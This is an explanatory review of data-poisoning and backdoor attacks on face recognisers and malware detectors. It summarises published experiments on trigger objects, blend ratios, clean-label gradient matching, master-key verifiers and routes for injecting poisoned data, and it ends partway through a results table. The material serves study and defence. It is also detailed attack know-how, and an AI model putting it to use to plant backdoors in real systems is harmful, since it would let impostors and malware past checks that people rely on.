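# Data-poisoning attacks on face recognition and malware detectors, and what they show about training-set integrity

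## How face recognisers and malware detectors learn, and where an attacker can add data

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. Developers train face recognisers and malware detectors on a large body of labelled examples, called a training set, instead of writing rules for telling faces apart or identifying harmful programs. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. A poisoned sample is an example that an attacker has crafted or altered to change what the model learns. Anyone who can get one into the training set has some influence on the finished model without modifying it directly.

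Attackers poison the training data of face recognisers and malware detectors because these systems' mistakes can open a door, unlock a payment app or let a malicious program run. Both systems also need more examples than their builders can produce or check by hand, so the builders take many of them from elsewhere.

### How a face recogniser learns

The simplest design is closed-set identification, which matches each face to one person on a fixed list. The training set contains photographs of everyone on the list, each labelled with the person's name. A neural network passes the pixels of a new photograph through many layers of simple arithmetic to compute a score for each name, and the system picks the name with the highest score. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an office that uses such a system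 instead of staff badges. Unless the builder also requires a minimum score, the system will identify even a stranger as someone on the list.

A phone that checks its owner's face does a different task, called verification, in which it decides whether a face matches one claimed identity. The owner may not have been in the training set, so the network cannot rely on a learned score for that person. Instead, it learns to compare faces by turning each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that photographs of the same person have embeddings close together and those of different people are far apart.

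Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network for this directly, using photographs in threes: an anchor a, another picture p of the same person, and a picture n of somebody else. Training pushes the network towards satisfying

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

where f(x) is the embedding of photograph x, 128 numbers long, and α is a margin that the team set to 0.2. To verify a user, the system measures the squared distance between the new embedding and a stored one, and accepts the user if the distance does not exceed a threshold. FaceNet's distances run from 0 for identical faces up to 4. On a handful of pairs with awkward lighting and poses, a threshold of 1.1 sorted every one correctly. A looser threshold turns away fewer genuine users and lets in more impostors, so Schroff and colleagues report two rates: the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts,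 and the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly accepts.

In closed-set identification, a photograph that an attacker files under the victim's name directly affects how the network recognises the victim. In verification, the victim may not be in the training set, and the attacker must either distort how the network compares faces in general or target the victim's stored record.

### Where the photographs and names come from

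FaceNet learned from 100 to 200 million pictures of about 8 million people. Public sets are smaller but have grown quickly. CASIA-WebFace, from 2014, holds 494,414 images of 10,575 people, which its makers took from the film site IMDb without asking the people shown (*Beyond Real Faces*, 2025). WebFace42M, from 2021, has 42 million images of 2 million people. That is too many faces to label by hand. Kim, Jain and Liu explain in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) that makers of such sets usually use clustering or matching software to assign identities, and that wrong ones remain even after cleaning.

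In *Different Defects, Different Effects*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) audited MS1MV3, an already cleaned set of 5,179,510 images under 93,431 identities. They still found people split across two or more labels, cartoons and statues among the faces, and so many near-copies that the best-performing clean-up removed 15.44 percent of the images. These defects look like accidents of collection rather than attacks, but where defects on this scale survive cleaning, a few dozen deliberate additions would not stand out.

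Anyone who puts pictures on the web can supply training data. An attacker can also change the data after it has been labelled. The makers of some datasets publish only a list of web addresses with a name beside each, and every user downloads the pictures afresh. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that whoever controls an address at the time of download decides what the user receives. They found that in three older face datasets, between 3.7 and 6.5 percent of the images were on internet domains whose registration had lapsed. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out this attack.

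A company can collect its own pictures instead. Apple's *Facial matching security* describes networks developed with over a billion images, including infrared and depth images from studies whose participants gave informed consent. Anonymous web users cannot add images to those studies, but a dishonest employee could. Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who belongs to a data-collection team, or who has compromised one of its members, and who adds between a few and a few dozen samples.

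An attacker can also add data after the network has been trained. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) divides the life of a biometric system into development, enrolment, recognition and template updating. At enrolment, the system captures the user's face and stores one or more embeddings of it as the user's template. Someone who can interfere with enrolment can plant false data in the template. The system may later add new embeddings automatically, to keep up with beard growth, ageing and changes in lighting. Apple's Face ID, for instance, may keep the numbers computed during a successful unlock and use them for a limited number of further matches. It can also learn from a failed attempt if the match was close enough and the user enters the passcode immediately afterwards. Lovisotto and colleagues note that systems generally apply the same threshold for updating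 a template as for letting the user in. The template works like a small training set, which an attacker can poison through the camera without access to the photographs that trained the network.

### How a malware detector learns

Dynamic analysis examines a suspicious program by running it in a virtual machine and recording what it does, while static analysis reads the file without running it. Static analysis is fast, and *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes it as often the first line of defence on a user's computer, since it can block a program before it starts.

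A static detector commonly represents a file as a feature vector, a list of measured properties. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 3.2 million files, uses a vector of 2,568 numbers. Some record the size of the file, how often each byte value occurs and how random the contents look. Others record whether any of 76 suspicious strings or patterns appear, what the headers contain, how many signing certificates the file carries and how recent the latest one is, and which warnings software gives when it tries to parse the file. The detector receives no other information about the file. An attacker can change many of these numbers without changing what the program does, and can therefore use them to mark a file.

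According to Severi and colleagues, builders of malware detectors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled samples. The harmless ones are a large part of the difficulty, because legitimate software includes in-house programs, many versions of popular products and the output of many different compilers. The supply of malware also keeps changing. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports an average of 500,000 malicious files detected per day in 2025.

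Security companies get additional files from sharing services. VirusTotal began as a website where anyone could submit a suspicious file and see the verdicts of many antivirus scanners, while the antivirus companies received new samples. Submitted files can also reach premium customers, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*. A detector's builder may add a smaller collection of files that its own staff have vetted, but much of the training set comes from strangers, including people who write malware.

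The labels come from the scanners too. Joyce and colleagues scanned their files with about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared, and malicious if at least five products with no known business or data-sharing ties to one another flagged it. They discarded files that fitted neither rule. Without the waiting period, 6,315 malicious files in the collection would have counted as harmless, because no scanner flagged them at first.

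A new malware detector learns from labels based on the verdicts of older ones, so outsiders can indirectly influence the labels as well as the files. The person who submits a file cannot write its label, but the label depends on how antivirus scanners react to the file, and that person can build the file to affect their reaction. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) used this in *Trust Under Siege* to obtain false labels from antivirus engines.

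### Poisoning, evasion and their varieties

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input after training so that an unpoisoned model misjudges it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of ID.me, a service that checks faces for state unemployment offices. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. These attempts did not require access to the training data. Poisoning takes more work at the outset, but the attacker may be able to exploit the resulting weakness many times because it is inside the model.

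What the weakness looks like depends on the attacker's aim. A backdoor is a learned rule that gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger is present, such as a pair of glasses or a particular set of file attributes, and leaves other behaviour nearly unchanged. Severi and colleagues define the ideal case by comparing two models, which can be called C (trained on clean data) and B (backdoored). For every ordinary input x, and every input z that carries the trigger,

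B(x) = C(x) and B(z) = t ≠ C(z)

where t is the attacker's chosen answer and C(z) is the correct one. In malware detection t always means "harmless". A backdoor demands two acts of the attacker, one during training and one afterwards, when someone has to wear the glasses or release the marked malware.

Targeted poisoning makes the model misjudge inputs the attacker has chosen, such as one specific program, without adding a trigger to them. Accuracy-degrading poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, aims to make the model unreliable for everyone. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, the attackers filled spam with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter that learned from those messages began to block legitimate mail too.

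Attacks also differ in who sets the labels. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker assigns false labels, as an insider could by filing a stranger's photograph under the director's name. In a clean-label attack, the attacker does not control the labels, and each poisoned sample keeps its correct one. For example, a marked but harmless program is still labelled harmless. NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples but assume less about what the attacker can do. Severi and colleagues regard clean-label attacks as the case that matters for malware, because third-party scanners assign the labels.

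Real attacks do not always fit neatly into those that change labels and those that change only the data. For example, someone who takes over an expired web address listed in a face dataset cannot edit the name beside it, but can put a different person's face at that address, which makes the label false.

### What the attacker knows and can reach

Studies of poisoning make very different assumptions about how much the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and the design of the model, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know which features a malware detector measures but not its training set. An attacker who cannot inspect the real model may train a surrogate model, craft poisoned samples against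 it and hope that they also work on the real one.

Attackers differ in what they know about a system and in what data they can change. In the work of Chen and colleagues, an insider knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set, but can add samples and choose their labels. In one of their experiments, five photographs were enough for the attack to succeed. The attacker studied by Lovisotto and colleagues cannot access the training set and has never seen the victim's stored template, but has one picture of the victim and can stand in front of the camera. Severi and colleagues start with an attacker who can alter training data almost freely, then add restrictions until the attacker can change only features that can be altered without breaking the program. They exclude attackers who run the training themselves, which research on image models often assumes, because security companies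 prefer to control their own training.

A white-box result shows the worst case, in which the attacker knows everything about the system. It is less useful for judging what an outsider who can only upload data could do.

### Three measures, and what an accuracy test misses

Most experiments with backdoors come down to three fractions:

- Attack success rate = the attacker's test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen answer ÷ all the attacker's test inputs
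- Clean accuracy = untampered test inputs that the model answers correctly ÷ all untampered test inputs
- Poisoning ratio = poisoned samples ÷ all samples in the training set

In a hypothetical example, an office trains a closed-set face recogniser on 20,000 photographs, 40 of which come from an insider. Those 40 show various people in the same red-framed glasses, all labelled as the finance director. The poisoning ratio is 40 ÷ 20,000, or 0.2 percent. When the builder tests the model on 2,000 ordinary photographs of staff, it identifies 1,958 correctly, a clean accuracy of 97.9 percent. The insider's friends then take 100 photographs of themselves wearing the glasses. The model identifies 92 of them as the director, an attack success rate of 92 percent.

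Suppose that a model trained without the 40 photographs would have got 1,960 right, or 98.0 percent. The builder never trained that model, so he or she can't compare the two scores. Even if the builder could, a difference of two photographs in 2,000 (0.1 of a percentage point) would not look suspicious, because a test of this size measures accuracy only to within about 0.3 of a percentage point (one standard error).

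A bigger test of the same kind would not help. If a share q of the test photographs shows staff other than the director in the red glasses, the accuracy that the builder measures is at best about

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × (1 − attack success rate)

An ordinary test set contains no such photographs, so q is zero and the builder would measure the same 97.9 percent accuracy whether the attack success rate was 0 or 100 percent. If two of the 2,000 pictures included the glasses, q would be 0.001 and the measured accuracy would fall by about 0.09 of a percentage point. To measure the attack's effect properly, the builder would have to photograph people in red-framed glasses on purpose, but only the insider knows that the trigger is a pair of glasses and what kind.

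Targeted poisoning escapes the test for much the same reason, because the test data is unlikely to include the input the attacker chose. But NIST notes that accuracy-degrading poisoning is usually detectable from the standard performance figures, since the attacker is trying to cause a large drop in them.

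## Experiments on face classifiers

Most later work on poisoned face recognisers builds on experiments that Chen and colleagues published in 2017. Earlier poisoning studies mostly examined attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. They often assumed that the attacker knew the model and its training data, and some allowed the attacker to supply up to a fifth of the training set. Chen and colleagues assumed an insider who knows neither the model nor the training data and adds only a small number of falsely labelled photographs.

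### The faces and the networks

Chen and colleagues used images from Tel Aviv University's *YouTube Faces*, a collection of 3,425 videos of 1,595 people, cut into single frames. They dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images, which left 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. They split these into a training set, a test set with ten images per person, and a separate pool from which the attacker made poisoned samples, so the attacker never used the model builder's images.

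Chen and colleagues attacked two networks, DeepID and VGG-Face. They trained all nine layers of DeepID on the poisoned set. VGG-Face has 38 layers and had already been trained on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 celebrities, so they replaced and trained only the last layer. Without poisoning, DeepID identified 97.83 percent of the test images correctly and VGG-Face 99.56 percent. They counted an answer as a success only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85. Both networks do closed-set identification, which means they choose from a fixed list of people, so the results do not carry over directly to a phone that verifies its owner.

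The clean accuracy overstates how well the network recognises people, because the images are video frames. According to Tel Aviv University, 591 of the 1,595 people appear in only one video. Dropping people with few images removed 312, so at least 279 of the remaining 1,283 had a single video. Their training and test frames must come from the same clip, and a network can score well on such frames without being able to recognise the person on another day.

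### One photograph as the key

Chen and colleagues call the trigger a key. In their simplest attack the key is a single photograph k, for instance of the attacker. The attacker makes a few slightly different copies and files them all under the victim's name. Each copy is

x = clip(k + δ), with every entry of δ between −5 and 5

where δ is random noise and "clip" keeps the colour values within their normal range of 0 to 255. The noise changes each value by at most 2 percent of the scale, so to a human eye the copies look the same.

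After training on a set poisoned with five noisy copies of the key, DeepID identified the key and 20 new noisy copies as the victim, with a probability of almost 1. The attack succeeded on every image in all ten runs of the experiment. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50 and 97.85 percent. Five copies were also enough to attack VGG-Face.

The 20 test images were all the same photograph with new noise, and the team did not try a second photograph of the same person. They repeated the attack with 50 pictures they had taken themselves, again with complete success, but each picture served as its own key. The experiment therefore shows that a network will memorise one picture under a wrong name after seeing five near-copies of it. That would help an attacker who can submit a stored image file. The experiment did not measure the success rate for someone standing in front of a camera,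 where pose, expression and light differ from one picture to the next.

### A pattern as the key

A pattern works on many faces. In the version that Chen and colleagues call blended injection, the attacker mixes a pattern k into an ordinary photograph x:

x′ = α·k + (1 − α)·x

The blend ratio α runs from 0 (no pattern) to 1 (only the pattern). With α = 0.2, a pixel with the value 100 in the face and 200 in the pattern becomes 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120. The attacker can use a low α in the training photographs to hide the pattern from anyone who inspects them, and a higher α later to trigger the trained network.

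The team blended a pattern of random noise into 115 photographs of various people at α = 0.2 and added them to the training set under the target's name. Clean accuracy was practically unchanged at 97.82 percent. The attack's success rate depended heavily on the strength of the noise in the test images, rising from 1.83 percent at α = 0.1 to 53.74 percent at 0.2 and 97.43 percent at 0.5. The often-quoted 97 percent therefore applies to an attacker who can edit the image before it reaches the network and make it half noise. A Hello Kitty cartoon worked at lower blending strengths. With the cartoon at α = 0.02 in training and 0.2 in the test images, the attack succeeded 83.00 percent of the time with 115 poisoned samples and 91.79 percent with 230.

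An attacker who uses glasses as the trigger can wear them instead of editing a photograph at the time of use. To imitate this, Chen and colleagues pasted pictures of purple sunglasses and black-framed reading glasses onto photographs of faces, changing only the pixels the glasses covered. With medium-sized glasses, 57 poisoned samples gave a success rate of around 90 percent, while clean accuracy stayed between 97.5 and 98 percent. Other glasses did not set off the backdoor.

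Anyone inspecting the training set would see those glasses, so the team also tried fading them to α = 0.2 in the training photographs and showing them at full strength after training. The purple sunglasses still had a success rate above 90 percent with 57 samples. The black frames mostly failed, with success rates of 7.25 percent for 57 samples at the large size and 22.13 percent for 115 samples at the medium size. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses work better because they cover more of the area around the eyes. With 577 samples, every combination of glasses and size exceeded 90 percent.

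Most of VGG-Face had been trained only on clean data, and it resisted some patterns better and others worse. The attack needed 230 poisoned samples with the purple sunglasses to reach a 93.13 percent success rate, and 1,154 with the faded version to reach 95.12 percent. With the noise pattern, 11 samples were enough for 99.86 percent. Builders can't assume that starting from a clean pre-trained network makes poisoning harder.

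### How small is a small number of samples?

Fifty-seven photographs out of 600,000 make a poisoning ratio of about 0.01 percent. But all 57 go under one name. There are 600,000 ÷ 1,283, or about 468, images per person on average, so a target with the average number would end up with 525 images, of which the 57 false ones are about 11 percent. The same sum for the other counts gives:

| Poisoned samples | Share of the whole set | Share of an average target's images |
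|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0008% | 1% |
| 57 | 0.01% | 11% |
| 115 | 0.02% | 20% |
| 577 | 0.1% | 55% |
| 1,154 | 0.2% | 71% |

These figures are illustrative, because the number of images varies widely from person to person. The shortest clip in the collection has 48 frames and the longest has 6,070. For a target with 100 images, 57 false ones would make up 36 percent of the total, while for a person with 6,070 they would make up less than 1 percent. The team also set aside some of the 600,000 images for testing and for the attacker, so the actual number per person in training was somewhat lower.

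The poisoned share of the target's images also helps explain why so few samples work. To stop people with long videos from dominating, Chen and colleagues drew 90 images of each person in every pass through the training set, 115,470 in all. For the average target, about 10 of the 90 would be poisoned. DeepID trained for 450 such passes, so it would have processed poisoned samples roughly 4,400 times, always labeled with the same name.

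A builder who inspects 1,000 images drawn at random from the whole set has about a 9 percent chance of finding any of the 57 poisoned images. Checking 20 images in the average target's folder gives about a 90 percent chance of finding one, which would show somebody else's face under the target's name. But the builder doesn't know whose folder to check, and checking 20 images for each of the 1,283 people would mean inspecting more than 25,000. The team also tried an automatic filter for unusual images, which removed none of the poisoned samples.

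### Real objects in front of a camera

Glasses pasted into a photograph keep the angle and lighting the software gives them. To find out whether real glasses work, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles in each of two pairs, black sunglasses and red-framed reading glasses, for a total of 50 photographs. For each friend in turn, they poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four in the same glasses, plus up to 180 photographs with digitally added glasses, and then tested the network on the friend they had left out. Because that friend's face was not in the training set, this test is closer to an intruder at a door than the tests with pasted patterns are.

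Success varied widely between people and between networks. With faded sunglasses in the edited photographs, two of the five friends passed as the target in all their pictures after 40 poisoned samples, while the other three did not reach 100 percent even with 200. Reading glasses worked less well, with every friend succeeding in at least 20 percent of the photographs after 80 samples. One friend in reading glasses fooled VGG-Face every time after 20 samples but did not fool DeepID every time even after 200.

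Each percentage is based on five test photographs per person and pair of glasses, so it can change only in steps of 20 points. A trigger that worked 60 percent of the time would still succeed in every photograph in about one in thirteen sets of five. The experiment is good evidence that real glasses can activate a backdoor, including for strangers and at steep angles, but five photographs are too few to estimate well how often they would.

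Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, built a much larger test. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors: 535 without any trigger and 2,670 with one of seven objects. The attacker again adds falsely labelled photographs and has no other control over training. The team poisoned three pre-trained networks and retrained their last two layers, using each volunteer in turn as the target. With a quarter of the training set poisoned, the average attack success rates were as follows, with clean accuracy in brackets:

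| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 98% (90%) | 96% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (92%) |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (93%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 95% (97%) | 81% (94%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 99% (100%) | 98% (94%) |
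| Clip-on earrings | 69% (92%) | 58% (89%) | 85% (63%) |

An unpoisoned network identified 10 percent of such photographs as the target, as expected when one volunteer in ten is the target. Wenger and colleagues describe the effect on clean accuracy as negligible, which is true for sunglasses. With dots and tattoos, ResNet50's clean accuracy fell from 99 to 90 percent, a drop that might lead a careful builder to investigate.

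Wenger and colleagues also conclude that the attacker must poison 15 to 25 percent of the training set, over a thousand times Chen and colleagues' ratio. Part of the difference comes from the smaller training set in these experiments. Four-fifths of the 535 clean photographs went into training, or about 43 per volunteer. At 25 percent, the attacker would need about 143 poisoned samples, more than three times the number of genuine photographs of the target. The 143 samples are still within the range that Chen and colleagues used.

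The attack worked nearly as well for a weaker attacker who could contribute only the ten volunteers' photographs. The team mixed the volunteers with 65 public figures, poisoned a quarter of the volunteers' photographs and chose a public figure as the target. Sunglasses still succeeded every time, and the bandana and both tattoos succeeded in at least 97 percent of cases. The success rate dropped to 85 percent for dots and 68 percent for tape. In a few further tests with up to 500 people, sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95 percent.

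These high rates come from tests on volunteers who also appeared in the training set, with and without the objects, whereas Chen and colleagues excluded each test person from training. This difference may be one reason the later results are so much more even. It may also be relevant to a disagreement over whether digitally added objects can replace real ones in the poisoned photographs. Chen and colleagues found that an attacker had to include some real photographs of people in the glasses. Wenger and colleagues trained on faces with only digitally added sunglasses or bandanas, and the real objects then activated the backdoor about as well as the digital ones. If that holds more widely, the attacker can prepare the poison on a computer without photographing anyone.

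Poor image quality gave little protection. Wenger and colleagues blurred and compressed the test photographs and added noise to them. Attacks using the sunglasses or bandana often kept working even after the network had begun to misidentify ordinary faces. Faces taken from new phone videos of volunteers wearing the bandana passed as the target 95 percent of the time.

### Where the object sits

Earrings failed as a trigger, although they are about as large as the tattoos. Wenger and colleagues mapped which parts of a photograph most influenced the network's output and found that it relied on the middle of the face, even after training on photographs with earrings. An object at the edge of the face therefore has little effect.

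They checked this by moving the objects. When they digitally shifted the earring to the centre of the face and retrained VGG16, the earring's success rate rose from 69 to 99 percent. When they moved the sunglasses and bandana down to the neck, success fell from 99 to 81 percent for the sunglasses and from 98 to 72 percent for the bandana. Clean accuracy also dropped, to between 90 and 93 percent. They suggest that the network cannot use the earring, so it instead learns facial features that the falsely labelled photographs have in common. It then finds those features in ordinary photographs and gives the target's name by mistake.

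DenseNet is a partial exception to this pattern. It classified 100 percent of the attacker's photographs as the target when the sunglasses were at the neck, compared with 95 percent when they were on the face. With the bandana at the neck, the rate was 95 percent. But accuracy on clean photographs fell to 82 percent with the sunglasses at the neck and 64 percent with the bandana there. A network that misclassifies a third of ordinary faces, and tends to label those faces as the target, will produce a high attack success rate even if it has learned little about the bandana. Such a model would also fail the builder's accuracy test, so an object on the face remains the better choice for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed.

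### When the trigger is not quite the one in training

An attacker can choose a trigger object but has less control over its angle, distance and lighting. In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) measured how much a trigger can change and still activate a backdoor. They used a copy of VGG-Face that other researchers had backdoored by computing a square, coloured trigger from the finished network and then retraining the network to react to it. This method requires access to the model itself, so the study is evidence about how triggers behave, not about how much poisoned data an attacker needs.

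With the trigger unaltered, the success rate was 89 percent on people the network was trained to recognise and close to 100 percent on others. Most changes to the trigger lowered the rate, and shifting or covering the square lowered it most. Shrinking the square reduced success more than enlarging it did, and covering the inner or upper-left part reduced success more than covering the same area elsewhere. Sharpening had almost no effect. A few changes raised the rate, including higher contrast and a shift towards the centre of the picture. Changes too slight for a person to see never brought the rate below one half, so the backdoor tolerates some error in placing the trigger.

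Eight volunteers then held a printed copy of the square next to their faces in front of a webcam. The printed and digital versions succeeded at similar rates when moved, turned or resized in the same way, although the network's confidence scores were usually lower for the printed version. Lower scores would matter in a system like Chen and colleagues', which rejects any answer with a probability below 0.85. A frame on the screen also showed the volunteers where to hold the printed square, and an intruder would probably not have that help.

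The square worked better on photographs where it did not touch the face, which seems to contradict Wenger and colleagues. Pasquini and Böhme traced much of this to face size. The photographs with the square clear of the face mostly showed small faces, which the network had trouble recognising even before the tampering. After the tampering, when the network misidentified a face, it nearly always labelled it as the target. When the researchers removed the square completely, the gap between the two kinds of photograph grew even wider. They saw the same bias in a backdoored network that estimates people's ages. It was right only about 55 percent of the time to begin with, and after the tampering it gave the attacker's chosen answer for at least 40 percent of photographs with no trigger. An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless we know how often the model gives the attacker's answer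 without the trigger.

Pasquini and Böhme suggested that an attacker might make a trigger more robust by varying it during poisoning. *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021) applies that idea to face recognition, using photographs of people wearing accessories and transforming them again before each round of training. An attacker who only supplies data cannot control what happens between rounds, but could submit several transformed versions of each photograph.

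Other objects may also activate a tolerant trigger, which is a drawback for the attacker. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers with 26 everyday accessories. More than half of these, especially hats and headbands, activated the bandana backdoor over 50 percent of the time. But only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated the sunglasses backdoor. This was because three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs, which taught the network that glasses in general do not indicate the target. When the team removed those three people and retrained the network, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. YouTube Faces presumably contains many people in glasses, which would help explain why the wrong glasses never activated Chen and colleagues' backdoor.

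Accidental activations make a backdoor easier to find. If any hat activates it, ordinary test photographs may well contain the trigger, and the logs will show staff misidentified as the finance director. Wenger and colleagues reduced accidental activations by adding correctly labelled photographs of people in other bandanas, but did not eliminate them.

### Poisoning with correct labels

The poisoned samples described so far all show one person under another's name, which a human checker can notice. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, tried to avoid false labels. They collected 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers and seven accessories. In their attack, the attacker slightly alters the pixels of genuine, correctly labelled photographs of the target without the accessory. Once a classifier is trained on these photographs, one particular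 person, such as an employee working with the attacker, can put on the accessory and pass as the target.

The most effective method exploits the way a network learns. Each training photograph pushes the network's internal numbers in some direction, called a gradient. A photograph of the employee in sunglasses, falsely labelled as the target, would push them in the direction the attacker wants. Since the attacker cannot use a false label, he or she adjusts the target's own photographs until they push in nearly the same direction, by minimising

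1 − (g_p · g_a) ÷ (‖g_p‖ ‖g_a‖)

where g_p is the gradient from the altered photographs and g_a is the one the attacker wants. The expression is zero when the two point exactly the same way.

Dao and colleagues state their ratios as a share of the target's photographs, so they can be compared directly with the 11 percent worked out above. With sunglasses as the trigger, altering 5 percent of the target's photographs by up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel gave success rates between 85 and 99 percent for five pairs of employee and target. At 8 steps, one pair still reached 97 percent, but the other four reached only 23, 16, 7 and 0 percent. The stronger changes leave visible specks. Smoothing the changes helped considerably, and for another pair it raised success at 8 steps from 52 to 98 percent.

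The best trigger object depends on who wears it and whom they imitate. With a tenth of the target's training photographs altered, a face mask succeeded 94 percent of the time for one employee-target pair and 59 percent for another. For the same two pairs, a small sticker succeeded 0 and 65 percent of the time, and sunglasses, the most dependable trigger in the earlier studies, succeeded 47 and 25 percent of the time. In one pair, the classifier mistook the employee for the target in 26 percent of the sunglasses photographs even before any training photographs were altered, probably because the target wore eyeglasses in some of them.

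Dao and colleagues also assume an attacker who knows more than Chen and colleagues' insider. This attacker knows the design of the network, has access to the training set and can photograph the employee in the accessory beforehand. The backdoor could still be activated by accident, and one meant for a fake beard also responded to similar-looking objects about half the time. A change to the method made it ignore most other people wearing the beard but barely reduced its response to similar-looking objects.

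## Experiments on face verification and complete authentication systems

A phone or an entry gate usually has to compare people who were not in the training set, unlike the classifiers in the previous experiments. Researchers call this open-set recognition. A backdoor that links red glasses to the finance director's name is of little direct use there, because the builder discards the list of names after training and keeps only the part of the network that computes embeddings. The attacker needs the trigger to change the embedding itself, in a way that still affects comparisons with people who enrol later.

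An authentication system also has other stages before the comparison. A detector finds the face in the camera image and marks landmarks such as the eyes. Alignment software then rotates and crops the picture so that the eyes are in the same place in every image, and an anti-spoofing network tries to reject printed photographs and replayed videos. Any of these stages can distort or remove a trigger. But the detector and the anti-spoofing network also learn from data, so an attacker could target either of their training sets too.

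### A face that matches everyone

In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) presented what they believed was the first backdoor for open-set verification. The trigger is the attacker's own face, which is meant to let the attacker pass as any enrolled user.

Their verifier takes two photographs, X and Y. Two copies of a network each turn one photograph into a list of 1,792 numbers, and the verifier takes the absolute difference between the two lists, number by number. Two further layers turn those differences into f(X, Y), the probability that the photographs show the same person, and the verifier accepts the user if it is above 0.5. The verifier learns from pairs labelled "same" or "different". To poison it, the team took a share α of the pairs, replaced one photograph in each with a picture of the attacker,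 and labelled the pair "same".

The team trained the network on photographs from VGGFace2 after removing everyone who also appeared in the test sets, which left about 2.9 million photographs of 8,077 people. The victims were 5,749 people from the LFW dataset and 1,595 from YouTube Faces. None of them appeared in the training data, so they represent users who enrol after the attack. Each of the three researchers played the attacker in turn, using ten photographs for the poisoning and three others for the test, taken with different cameras, poses and lighting.

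With α = 0.01, a single photograph of the attacker matched between 56 and 79 percent of the LFW victims. With three attempts, each using a different photograph, the attacker passed as 84 to 86 percent of them. An unpoisoned verifier accepted the same researchers, who played the attackers, as at most 2.7 percent of the victims in three attempts. Poisoning reduced accuracy on ordinary pairs only slightly, from 94.5 percent to between 93.5 and 94.3 percent. On YouTube Faces, where the team reported results for one researcher, three attempts succeeded against 90 percent of victims. Raising α to 0.03 increased the three-attempt success rate to about 99 percent on both datasets.

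The verifier trained on about 20 million pairs, so the one percent that were false came to roughly 200,000. The attacker needed only ten photographs to make these false pairs, but also had to decide how the training program paired those photographs with everyone else's. Guo and colleagues assume an attacker who runs the whole training process, such as a cloud company that sells finished models. Their result is therefore evidence about dishonest suppliers, and it does not show that an outsider could do the same by contributing photographs.

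The verifier was also weak by current standards, and the team tested it on stored photographs instead of a live camera. But the attack has one practical advantage over printed patterns and masks, because the attacker presents a real, living face and an anti-spoofing check has no fake to reject.

### Why a master key is harder to make for embeddings

The last two layers of that verifier are trained to decide whether a pair of faces match, and they can presumably learn to recognise traces of the attacker's face in the differences between the pair. Many systems have no such layers and accept a user when two embeddings are close enough. To match every user in these systems, the attacker would need an embedding close to all of theirs, which is difficult when those embeddings are far apart.

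Suppose that a system scales all embeddings to length 1 and accepts two faces if the cosine of the angle between their embeddings is at least δ. Suppose also that the embeddings e₁, …, eₙ of n enrolled people are perpendicular to one another, which is roughly what a well-trained network produces for strangers. For any embedding m of length 1,

cos²(m, e₁) + … + cos²(m, eₙ) ≤ 1

If m matches all n people, each term is at least δ², so n can be at most 1/δ². With δ = 0.3, one face could match at most 11 people, however many had enrolled. Real embeddings are not exactly perpendicular, so this limit is only approximate.

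Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues tried to plant a master key in five embedding networks (*SoK*, 2025, revised January 2026). The attack never matched more than 15.2 percent of the pairs in a test set, even though one version let the attacker change the training procedure. The highest rates came from networks that had trained badly. On IRSE50, the rate stayed at or below 1.5 percent.

### Do classifier backdoors carry over?

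*Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* (Voth, Dane and colleagues, 2025) tested whether backdoors designed for closed-set classifiers still work when the system compares faces of people who weren't in its training data. Unnervik (2024) had complained that research on detecting backdoors gave open-set recognition little or no attention.

Voth and colleagues trained four well-known face recognisers to classify between 5 and 100 people, using training data that included poisoned photographs. They then used the resulting embeddings on people outside the training set. The triggers included sunglasses, a hat, a mask and a red square. The results below are for digitally added sunglasses, 100 training identities and a threshold at which one in 1,000 pairs of different people wrongly match.

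| Recogniser | Genuine pairs rejected | Trigger pairs that failed to match |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 57.5% | 81.1% |
| ArcFace | 59.1% | 29.5% |
| MagFace | 77.3% | 93.1% |
| QMagFace | 75.6% | 92.7% |

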